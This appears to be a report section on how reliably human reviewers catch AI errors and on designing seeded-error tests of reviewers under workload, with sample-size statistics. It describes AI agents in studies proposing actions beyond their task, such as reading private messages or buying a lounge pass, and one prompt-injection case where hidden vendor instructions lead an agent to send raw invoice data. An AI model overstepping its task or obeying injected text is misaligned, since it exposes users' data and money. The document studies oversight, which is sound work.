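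When teachers saw a score that was too harsh, their own grades were further from the fair grade if they thought the score came from an AI (1.59 points on average) than if they thought it came from a colleague (1.39 points). These raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

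The wrong score itself may have influenced teachers more than its label did. The researchers had marked every part of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers only had to count. Even so, when teachers thought the score came from a colleague, nearly half of its three-point error remained in their grades. Some teachers may have weighted the parts of the answer differently, and since every teacher saw a suggested score, the comparison can't show how they would have graded without one.

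Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Megalokonomou argues there that telling people an AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that training should show them how their own judgement goes wrong. A warning does seem to have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received one reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others, though people who noticed some errors may still have missed many more.

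Reviewers can also miss evidence that an AI is wrong. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Although the doctors could see who recovered, they judged the treatment moderately effective for the "less sensitive" group, even in the version where it had no effect on anyone.

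Experts can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Reviewers who trust AI too little would presumably let through fewer of its mistakes and reject more of its correct answers.

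### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Approving an action usually takes much less time than checking a document. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

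The 34 people who made a separate decision on each action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or 40%, and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

A 60% catch rate is much better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because ordinary people can judge "post publicly that the user is traveling" more easily than a line of code. The 60% may also understate how well people catch overreach, because Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and people could reasonably welcome some of those actions. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven approved the public post. Without the airport call, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls from 40% to 32%.

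Another 44 people worked with an automated filter that approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for them to review. Seven of those ten (70%) were overreaching, compared with seven of all eighteen (39%). These participants also had more time, about 12 seconds per decision. If interruptions were the main problem, they should have done better, but they approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The six-point difference between the groups could be chance. Eighteen decisions in about eleven minutes may also cause too little fatigue for a filter to help.

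In a third group, 35 people wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions.

Selection may explain part of this, since people who objected strongly to a kind of action could choose "never" and wouldn't see those requests. But it can't explain why the group's overall rate of blocking overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who judged every action. Yan also added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed to begin with. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

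### What the approval screen shows

People can catch an error only if the screen gives them enough information to recognise it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reader of the request would probably say yes.

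The researchers compared four screens, with 20 volunteers using each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that would break the user's instructions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and summed up their combined effect in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

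The last two columns follow from the rates that Hossain and colleagues report.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instructions and full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
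| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Between the first screen and the last, people became better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones and readier to refuse. The greater readiness to refuse contributed more to the rise in the catch rate. Alone, it would have raised the rate from 45% to about 67%, while the improvement in telling requests apart would have raised it to about 55%. But the better information kept false alarms at 14%. If people had become just as ready to refuse without getting better at telling requests apart, false alarms would have reached about 21%.

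Most of the improvement came from simply supplying the facts. It is uncertain whether organising them helped further, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was a fall of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People did equally badly with both screens on violations that depended on several linked steps, approving 7 of 30 with each.

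A summary also has to be correct, as every summary in the experiment was. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that produces the summaries, it identified 89% of violations. If reviewers stop 76% of the violations it identifies and none of the others, they stop 68% overall. Summaries may also make reviewers overconfident. In a study that Hossain and colleagues cite, a clearer display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

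The better screens took about twice as long as the simplest one, which might be a problem under heavier load. At the median times, 1,000 requests would take 4.5 hours with the short description and 9.2 hours with the organised evidence. A reviewer with six hours who used the organised evidence would have to skip a third of the requests or read less of each. Participants made twelve decisions in 20 minutes, so the test can't show whether people would still open the evidence by the end of such a day.

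### Deciding against the clock

A few experiments have put people under time pressure while an AI advised them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates, about half of which were substantially wrong. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

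To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far each expert moved from their first estimate with how far they remained from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The reliance score runs from 0, for ignoring the AI's answer, to 1, for adopting it. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points toward the AI and remains 10 points away, so the score is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one, a small but statistically significant increase.

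Greater reliance on AI doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. The AI may have reduced the countdown's effect, though the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert started on the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold and switched to the wrong side because of an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The 280 cases in each condition include many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the AI misled experts in more than 7% of the cases where it could have.

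When experts followed the AI across the threshold, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes the mistakes more severe. But with 19 cases in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to 21 points if the cases are independent, so there may be no effect.

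Emergency doctors seem to have coped better with time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases. After hearing a spoken report on each case, the clinicians had 30 seconds to finish deciding on treatment. In some cases an AI display summarised the patient's information and made recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. This display raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no AI, and accuracy did not differ significantly between cases with right and wrong recommendations.

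However, the clinicians often didn't wait for the advice. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 26, the clinician had already chosen the wrong treatment. Only eight wrong answers could have come from following the bad advice. The clinicians may also have felt little time pressure, since time ran out in only 8 of 816 decisions.

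Mastrianni and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments with non-experts, which suggest that it matters whether people see an AI's advice before or after making their own decision. When people saw the AI's prediction first, more time helped them move away from wrong predictions. When they made their own decision first, more time made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever came first. In the third experiment, showing people the AI's advice before they decided saved time when they were under time pressure, with similar accuracy.

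If this pattern holds for experts, time pressure should do the most harm to reviewers who start from a finished AI draft, because they always see the draft first.

### How far these tests resemble work

The table gives the conditions in each test. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Test | Items per person | Base rate of errors | Time limit | Session length | What participants knew about errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
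| Dissanayake and colleagues: agent's code | 6 tasks | 67%, half of them silent | None | About 6 to 11 minutes per silent defect | That the checks were basic, and their own results after three tasks |
| Dong and colleagues: ratings of videos | 120 ratings | About 28% planted | None | Two rounds of 12 videos | That the AI could be wrong |
| Goulas and colleagues: student grades | 1 grade | 100% | None | One short survey | Could work it out from the marked answers |
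| Biro and colleagues, described by PC Med Project: patient messages | 18 drafts | 22% | — | — | — |
| Yan: every action approved individually | 18 actions | 39% | None | About 11 minutes | That the study was about working with an AI assistant |
| Hossain and colleagues: approval screens | 12 requests | 50% | None | About 20 minutes | — |
| Rosbach and colleagues: tumour cells | 20 images, twice | About 50% | 10 seconds for half of the images | Two rounds, two weeks apart | — |
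| Mastrianni and colleagues: trauma care | 12 cases | 25% of recommendations | 30 seconds after each report | At most about 24 minutes of cases | That the AI could make mistakes |
| Johnson: invented disease | 40 cases, twice | 30% | None | Two rounds of 40 cases | Had seen the AI make errors in practice |

All of these studies are closer to calm tests than to load tests. The lowest base rate is 22%. In the coding study, two tasks in three had a defect, yet reviewers still missed most of the silent defects. Given the low-prevalence effect, the same people would probably miss a larger share if only one task in a hundred were faulty. Hossain and colleagues similarly caution, in discussing their own results, that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare.

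None of the tests reproduces a long queue. Apart from the video ratings, nobody judged more than 40 different items, and every session of known length was shorter than half an hour. Only Rosbach and colleagues compared the same people with and without time pressure, and they point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A reviewer with a long queue can save time on easy items and use it on hard ones, which a fixed ten seconds per item doesn't allow.

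Another difference could make the participants look worse than real reviewers. They mostly had no stake in what they were checking, which was for an agent or a patient that didn't exist. One programmer in the coding study said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more on a serious task.

Because these biases work in opposite directions, a company can't apply the 39% from the coding study or the 60% from Yan's to its own reviewers. But the results make a claim of 90% hard to accept without a test on the company's own work, since people fell well short of it even with frequent errors and short sessions. If a company's calm test does give 90%, the first thing to check is how easy the planted errors were, because participants in a single study caught 8% of one defect and 75% of another.

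The test with doctors' messages probably comes closest to a real job, since practising physicians did a task they might do every day, with the lowest base rate in the table. But reviewing 18 drafts in a simulation is still very different from clearing an inbox between appointments when most of the AI's replies may be fine for weeks at a time.

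## Designing a test that matches working conditions

For years, airports, medical laboratories and forensic laboratories have tested their own staff with methods similar to a load test. They have had to solve the same practical problems, such as making a planted item look ordinary and preventing harm if nobody catches it.

A hypothetical company uses AI to draft replies to customers' letters. Six reviewers each check 120 drafts a day in six productive hours, which gives them three minutes per draft. The company estimates from slow rechecks of approved letters that 2% of drafts contain a serious error, or about 14 of the 720 drafts a day.

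### Stating the claim and listing the errors

The company first has to write down a belief about its reviewers that a test could prove wrong. It should specify a volume, a kind of error and a minimum catch rate, as in "When reviewers handle up to 120 letters a day, they stop at least 80% of letters that contain a serious error." "Our reviewers catch AI mistakes" is too vague to test. The company should settle the wording before the test, because afterwards people will be tempted to decide that the errors reviewers missed weren't so serious.

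The claim also determines where to insert the seeded errors. The letters team sees every draft, so the company can put the errors straight into its queue. The choice is harder when software decides what people see. According to figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts at Anthropic reaches a person. If the filtering were random, a tester would have to plant about 2,000 transcripts for one to arrive. The odds should be better than that because the filter is meant to pick out the worst cases, but the tester learns nothing about the reviewers from a planted transcript that never reaches them. To test the reviewers, Anthropic would need to plant transcripts in the final queue, with the AI-written summaries that reviewers normally get. To test the whole system, it would plant them at the start and count every one that gets through.

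The next step is to list the errors that matter and give each a severity. For the letters team, including another customer's personal details would be critical. A wrong refund amount, a promise that contradicts company policy, or a missing appeal deadline would be serious. Clumsy sentences should not count as errors, because a reviewer with three minutes per letter is probably right to let them go, and counting them as misses would make the result harder to interpret.

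### Writing the errors and checking them

Test designers can easily write errors that are too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. Litvak worked from a list of 62 kinds of error, but the first batch was too basic to separate good tools from bad ones. Litvak made the errors harder partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best tool then caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the seven that no tool caught were all deletions. People may struggle with different errors than AI tools do, but a missing appeal deadline seems like a good candidate for a hard error because a letter can read perfectly well without one.

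The AI's own past mistakes are a good source of realistic errors. Mistakes found later, through a complaint or a slow recheck, are more useful than those the company's reviewers caught. The company shouldn't rely on the caught mistakes because its reviewers already know how to catch them.

The company should also vary the difficulty of the planted errors and report the catch rate for each level. Suppose it plants 40 obvious, 60 intermediate and 40 subtle errors, and reviewers catch 95%, 70% and 35% of them. The overall catch rate is 67%. But if 20% of the AI's real errors are obvious, 30% are intermediate and 50% are subtle, the same reviewers would catch only 57.5% of them.

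Litvak acknowledges not knowing how closely the planted errors match the errors in real papers. A ratio that Ghanem proposes offers a partial check:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

If the letters team misses 33% of seeded errors, and slow rechecks suggest that it misses 45% of the AI's real errors, ρ is about 1.4. Ghanem treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker tends to miss the same things the AI gets wrong, but it could also mean that the seeded errors were easier to catch. In both cases, the catch rate on seeded errors overstates the share of real errors the team catches.

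Experts should confirm each error without knowing which items contain one. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of radiologists for which three specialists read every mammogram independently, without knowing which women had cancer. The specialists decided whether each woman needed more tests and rated each finding as obvious, intermediate or subtle. If at least two agreed, their answer stood, and the panel met to settle the rest. The panel also identified healthy women whose mammograms looked suspicious enough to justify more tests. Experts could likewise identify error-free letters that deserve a second look, so that stopping one doesn't count as a false alarm.

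The experts should see only what reviewers see. If three experts with plenty of time can't find an error using the reviewers' screen, the problem is the screen, and the company shouldn't count that error against the reviewers.

To measure false alarms, the test also needs items that experts have confirmed are sound. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, included drug-free urine among the samples sent to 50 commercial laboratories, some openly as tests and some in disguise. The letters company could have its experts confirm a sample of ordinary drafts before reviewers see them, without adding to the reviewers' workload.

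Even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong. In a hidden test at the Houston Forensic Science Center, an analyst received what the testers thought was only cocaine and reported both cocaine and methamphetamine. The analyst was right, because the testers had contaminated the sample (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Whenever a reviewer disagrees with the key, someone should recheck it before recording a miss.

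The company must also decide in advance how to score a reviewer who isn't sure. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 mock cases in which Houston's examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases had been fired by the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, including 74% of those in which the items came from different guns.

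The laboratory counted these answers as satisfactory. That is reasonable, because it had deliberately included poor evidence and an examiner shouldn't guess. If only definite correct answers counted, though, the success rate would fall from 100% to 57%. For the letters team, passing a draft to a supervisor might count as a catch only if the supervisor finds the error.

### Do people do better when they know about the test?

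Evidence from laboratories suggests that people perform better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues summarise a 1977 national study in which laboratories received some samples that they knew were tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories reported more false negatives and more false positives on the disguised samples. The US Centers for Disease Control later sent prepared samples to laboratories through the same routes as patient samples. In *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded that laboratories that do well on declared tests don't necessarily do well on routine work. Staff who recognise a test can repeat the analysis or give it to their best analyst.

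The experiment that added cancer cases to radiologists' ordinary work had a similar result. The miss rate was more than twice as high in the clinic as in the laboratory.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, gave nine experienced radiologists a test that included mammograms the same radiologists had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than on the test, and their performance in the clinic varied less from one radiologist to another.

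Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in Gur's test didn't have the computer-aided diagnosis that was available in the clinic, which they may have relied on. Soh and colleagues tried to keep the conditions the same by having ten expert readers each reread about 200 mammograms from their own past work. When the readers could also see each woman's earlier mammograms, their new decisions agreed with their old ones almost as well as two readings under identical conditions do (0.72 or 0.73, compared with 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1). They seemed to catch more cancers in the test than in the clinic, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

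However, the choice of mammograms could have produced that increase without any change in how well people read them. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that reader had caught in the clinic and ten he or she had missed, which fixes the clinical catch rate at 50%. A reader who caught nine of the first ten and four of the other ten in the test would score 65%. A set made up mostly of cancers that readers had caught in the clinic would bias the comparison in the clinic's favour.

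Miglioretti and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of items matters. Their radiologists caught an average of 87% of cancers in everyday practice, but in the test they picked out only 69% of the cases that the expert panel thought needed follow-up. The test mammograms were probably just harder than usual, so this gap isn't strong evidence that tests underrate people. When the researchers checked how clinics had originally handled the same mammograms, they found that the clinics had caught 73% to 83% of the cancers, compared with 72% to 83% in the test. The comparison isn't perfect, because other radiologists had done most of the original readings.

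Reviewers who know they are being tested may therefore do better or worse than usual. They may score higher because they try harder, or lower because they lack their usual tools, background information or reasons to care about the outcome. An announced test for the letters team could use the same screen and customer records as the real job. Extra effort would then be the main difference, so the test would probably overstate how well the reviewers do at work.

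Known tests may still help identify who needs training, provided the tests are difficult enough. Across all of Miglioretti and colleagues' test sets, the correlation between radiologists' catch rates in the test and at work was only 0.15. It was 0.46 for the sets with fewer and harder-to-detect cancers.

*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* links the test results of 41 readers to changes in how many cancers they found at work. Readers who caught a higher share of cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (correlation 0.69). Readers who raised more false alarms in the test also tended to improve more, so the improvement may partly reflect a greater readiness to flag cases.

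### Three formats

In an announced simulation, the company copies a day's drafts, plants errors in some of them and has the reviewers work through the copies at the usual pace. It can set the volume, deadlines and base rate exactly, and no customer is at risk. But the simulation takes all six reviewers away from their work for a day. If 3% of the 720 drafts contain errors, the whole team is tested on only about 22 errors. The company could plant more, but then errors would be more common in the test than on the job.

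Unannounced seeding places errors in live work. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, and the field studies of screeners used these fakes to measure catch rates. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of working screeners in which 4% of images contained a fake.

Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the fakes help screeners notice real threats by making threats seem less rare. If that's right, the measured catch rate applies only while the fakes continue. If a company plants errors for a month and then stops, its reviewers may become less careful, and that month's catch rate may no longer hold.

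A projected weapon tests only the person at the screen. In a covert checkpoint test, an undercover tester tries to carry a prohibited item through security, so the outcome also depends on the hand search and on everyone else at the checkpoint. The letters company could similarly write in as a mock customer and see what comes back. This would test the AI, the reviewers and the dispatch system together but wouldn't show which of them had failed.

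The letters team should seed errors at a lower rate than Houston, which aims for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework. Houston's mock cases are ordinary cases with known answers, but every seeded letter contains an error. Seeding at 5% would add 36 faulty letters a day to the 14 real ones and raise the share of letters with errors from 2% to 6.7%. Seeding seven a day would raise it to about 3%.

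A surge drill sharply raises the volume to find out what reviewers do when they can't keep up, such as whether they let the queue grow or start to skim. The main danger is that real customers' letters get rushed treatment. To reduce it, the company can have three reviewers handle all 720 letters, which doubles their load to 240 each and halves their time to 1.5 minutes per letter, while the other three recheck letters before they go out. At three minutes each, those three can recheck 360 letters in a day, so the remaining 360 would require about 18 hours of overtime or have to go out late.

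The company should choose the day of the drill at random, because naturally busy days may bring different kinds of letters. It should also decide beforehand what would end the drill early, such as the oldest letter having waited a full day.

| Format | What it measures | Main costs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced simulation | The catch rate at a chosen volume when reviewers know about the test | A full day away from normal work | Reviewers try harder than usual, or lack their usual tools |
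| Unannounced seeding | The catch rate in ordinary work | Weeks of preparation, and staff to track every seeded item | Reviewers recognise the errors or warn each other, or a faulty letter reaches a customer |
| Surge drill | How the catch rate and waiting times change when volume jumps | Overtime, or delays to real work | Real errors get through because reviewers are rushing |

Unannounced seeding gives the most direct evidence for a claim about ordinary work. A simulation is a good way to try out the errors before seeding them, and a surge drill is worthwhile mainly when the claim covers surges.

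### Making seeded items look ordinary

The Houston laboratory began hiding mock cases among real ones in 2015. Its quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, prepare the evidence and invent a name, address and date of birth for each suspect. Several police officers let the staff submit requests in their names. The staff tell the officer about each request so the officer doesn't give the test away if an analyst calls with a question.

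By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 mock cases and recognised 51 of them, or about 6%. Some of the clues were small. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing more messily or with their other hand. Several blood samples arrived together with consecutive case numbers. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner identified a mock case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

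Two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. Supervisors now give similar mock cases to analysts who don't sit together.

Letters seeded with errors could have giveaways, such as a customer account opened the day before or wording that doesn't sound like the AI's. Reviewers who check a refund will look up the account, so each mock customer needs a believable history. The company should also avoid reusing an error, because one reviewer may mention it to another.

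The true recognition rate in Houston may be higher than 6%, since analysts could have recognised cases without reporting them. To encourage reporting, the laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card for each correct identification and charges $1 for each wrong one. Analysts must also explain what gave the case away, which helps the quality staff improve the next one. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Analysts looking out for mock cases may examine everything more carefully than usual. The letters company could avoid this by waiting until the end of the test to ask reviewers which letters they suspected.

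The laboratory rated all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, but it defined "satisfactory" narrowly. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, so nobody did it. The laboratory then added a third check for such requests. An organisation that looked only at the overall pass rate would have missed this problem.

Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs, which handled about 70 mock cases a month in 2018, needs at least two full-time staff. Letters should be easier to fake than blood samples or fired bullets, though setting up a mock customer for each one still takes time.

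### Keeping them away from customers

At the catch rates in the earlier example, reviewers would approve 46 of 140 seeded letters. The company has to stop all 46 from going out, and it shouldn't rely on a single safeguard. It could address the letters to invented customers at addresses it controls, and also set the dispatch system to hold them.

Houston takes similar precautions. The laboratory uses an internal list of DNA profiles, both staff members' and purchased ones, to keep mock samples out of the national DNA database. It searches fingerprints from property crimes and other nonviolent offences only in a local database, where it has registered volunteers' prints under false names, so it limits mock fingerprint cases to those offences.

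Some companies save approved letters as templates or use them to train the AI that writes the next drafts. A seeded error could then spread long after the test, even if no customer received the original letter. The test team therefore needs a list of everywhere letters go after approval.

### Treating reviewers fairly

Reviewers can give general consent to a test without knowing when it will happen. The company can tell them that it may plant errors in the output they review in the next few months. It can also tell them what it will record, who will see the results and how it will use them. Reviewers may be unusually careful just after the announcement, so it makes sense to wait several weeks before planting any errors.

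A single miss shouldn't lead to punishment. If six reviewers share 140 seeded errors, each sees about 23. If they are all equally good and catch 67% on average, each would miss seven or eight on average, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about five between the most and fewest misses. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would probably be punishing that reviewer for bad luck.

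Punishment could also spoil the test by encouraging people to stop any letter that looks slightly odd, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. If one reviewer does far worse than chance would explain, the company should first look at that person's workload and training.

To protect reviewers' privacy, the company should record only what it needs, mainly the decision on each letter, the time it took and whether the reviewer opened the customer's account. Managers need the team's results, and individual results can go to the reviewers themselves. The company should also say when it will delete the individual records.

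Employment law may limit how a company can test its reviewers. Rules on monitoring staff differ between countries, and some require employers to consult employee representatives first. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. A company should get legal advice and speak to any union or works council before it writes any errors for the test.

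### The letters test from pilot to debrief

The company starts with a one-week pilot of ten seeded letters to find out whether the dispatch system holds them, whether the mock accounts look convincing and whether reviewers' answers reveal mistakes in the key. The ten letters don't count towards the result. Houston also started small, with a few mock cases in toxicology, and took almost three years to extend the programme to its other sections.

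The main test then runs for 20 working days, with seven seeded letters a day. Each of the four listed kinds of error appears in 35 of the 140 letters, and each group of 35 has 10 obvious, 15 intermediate and 10 subtle errors. Software assigns the letters to reviewers and times of day at random, while giving each reviewer a similar mix of difficulty. The test covers whole shifts, including the last hour, and should include some of the busiest days. If none of the 20 days reaches 120 letters per reviewer, the test can't show how well reviewers catch errors at that volume.

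Reading the seeded letters takes about 21 minutes a day across the whole team, which shouldn't noticeably affect real work. Preparing the 140 letters takes much longer, about 93 hours at 40 minutes per letter for writing, expert checks and a mock account.

Someone outside the team's management holds the list of seeded letters. Each evening, that person confirms that every letter seeded so far is in the queue, with a supervisor, stopped by a reviewer or held after approval. If a letter is missing, the company pauses the test until the letter is found. If one has reached a real customer, the company apologises, corrects the mistake and stops the test until it has fixed the barrier that failed.

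After the last day, the test team removes any letters still waiting and deletes the mock accounts. It also searches the template library, the AI's training data and the monthly statistics for copies. The company tells reviewers that the test is over only after this cleanup is finished.

The debrief should happen soon afterwards, while people still remember the letters. Each reviewer privately sees the errors they caught and missed, and can challenge any that they think were correct. The team sees the combined results and discusses what made the missed errors hard to spot. The letters team may do better for a while afterwards, as the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment did once they had seen their results. The company should keep results from those weeks separate from the main test.

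Reviewers may also know why they missed certain errors when the records don't show the cause. For example, they might have overlooked most of the letters with no appeal deadline because the review screen cuts off the end of long letters. The company could then fix the screen and test reviewers on that kind of error again.

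## Sample sizes, scoring and comparison with calm conditions

By the end of the letters test, the company's reviewers have stopped or approved 140 seeded letters. The conclusions the company can draw depend on the number of letters, how much individual reviewers differ and what counts as a catch.

### How many seeded errors a claim needs

The arithmetic is simplest when reviewers miss nothing. If they miss each seeded error with probability p, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the chance that they catch all n errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p that brings this chance down to 5%:

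(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies this equation to side effects that no patient in a small trial has suffered. For reviewers, it means that a test needs 59 seeds, all caught, to support a miss rate under 5%, and 299 to support one under 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, or 5.1% for 59 seeds and 1.0% for 299.

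Good reviewers will often fall short of a perfect score. A team that misses 2% of errors is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 seeded errors. A company that wants to allow one miss needs 93 seeds. It has to choose the number before the test, because adding 34 seeds only after a miss would give the team two chances to pass.

When reviewers miss some errors, the company can calculate an exact confidence interval from the binomial distribution. Each row of the table shows a team that caught 90% of its seeds.

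| Seeded errors | Caught | Exact 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many seeded errors, so very small tests give imprecise estimates. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12 defects planted in formally verified code and accepted all 12 sound versions. The 95% intervals ran from 55% to 95% for defects found and from 76% to 100% for sound code accepted, so the auditor could be missing almost half of such defects.

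The letters company claims that its reviewers stop at least 80% of letters with a serious error. To support that claim at 95% confidence with 140 seeds, the reviewers would have to stop 121 of them, or 86%. A team whose true rate is 85% would do this only about a third of the time, while a team whose true rate is 90% would do it about 94% of the time. A sensible claim is therefore some way below the rate the company expects to measure.

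### Comparing calm and loaded work

Measuring the effect of load takes more seeds, because both catch rates are uncertain. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors in calm conditions, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for comparing two proportions. With equal numbers of seeds in each condition, it becomes

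n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it exists. With catch rates of 0.90 and 0.75, the formula gives (1.053 + 0.443)² / 0.0225, or about 100 seeds per condition.

With only 20 seeds per condition, the catch rate would have to fall to about 51% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the drop. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports the smallest effect its experiment could reliably detect, and companies should do the same. Otherwise, a manager who reads that a small test found "no significant difference" may conclude that load does no harm.

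To measure the effect of load, the company should make load the only difference between the two conditions. If the calm test also has more errors, or if reviewers know about it, the difference in results will combine all of these effects.

### When reviewers differ

The figure of 100 seeds assumes that the results are independent, but one reviewer may catch nearly everything while another misses a third. Ten results from one person then carry less information than ten results from ten people.

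To see how much less, count a catch as 1 and a miss as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single result. Suppose any two results from the same reviewer have a correlation of ρ. The sum of m results then contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of their average is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the results were independent, their mean would have a variance of σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect, and the required number of seeds grows in proportion to it. If each reviewer sees ten seeds and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the company needs about 190 seeds and 19 reviewers per condition.

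Even a correlation of 0.1 implies sizable differences between reviewers. ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from these differences, so at an average catch rate of 82.5%, a ρ of 0.1 means individual catch rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, so 0.1 is a reasonable guess for a company with no data of its own.

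The correlation may be lower among people with the same training. Measuring an individual airport screener's detection rate with a reliability of 0.7 takes about 100 fake threats, which implies a correlation of only about 0.02. With that correlation, using ten seeds per reviewer would raise the required total from 100 seeds to about 120.

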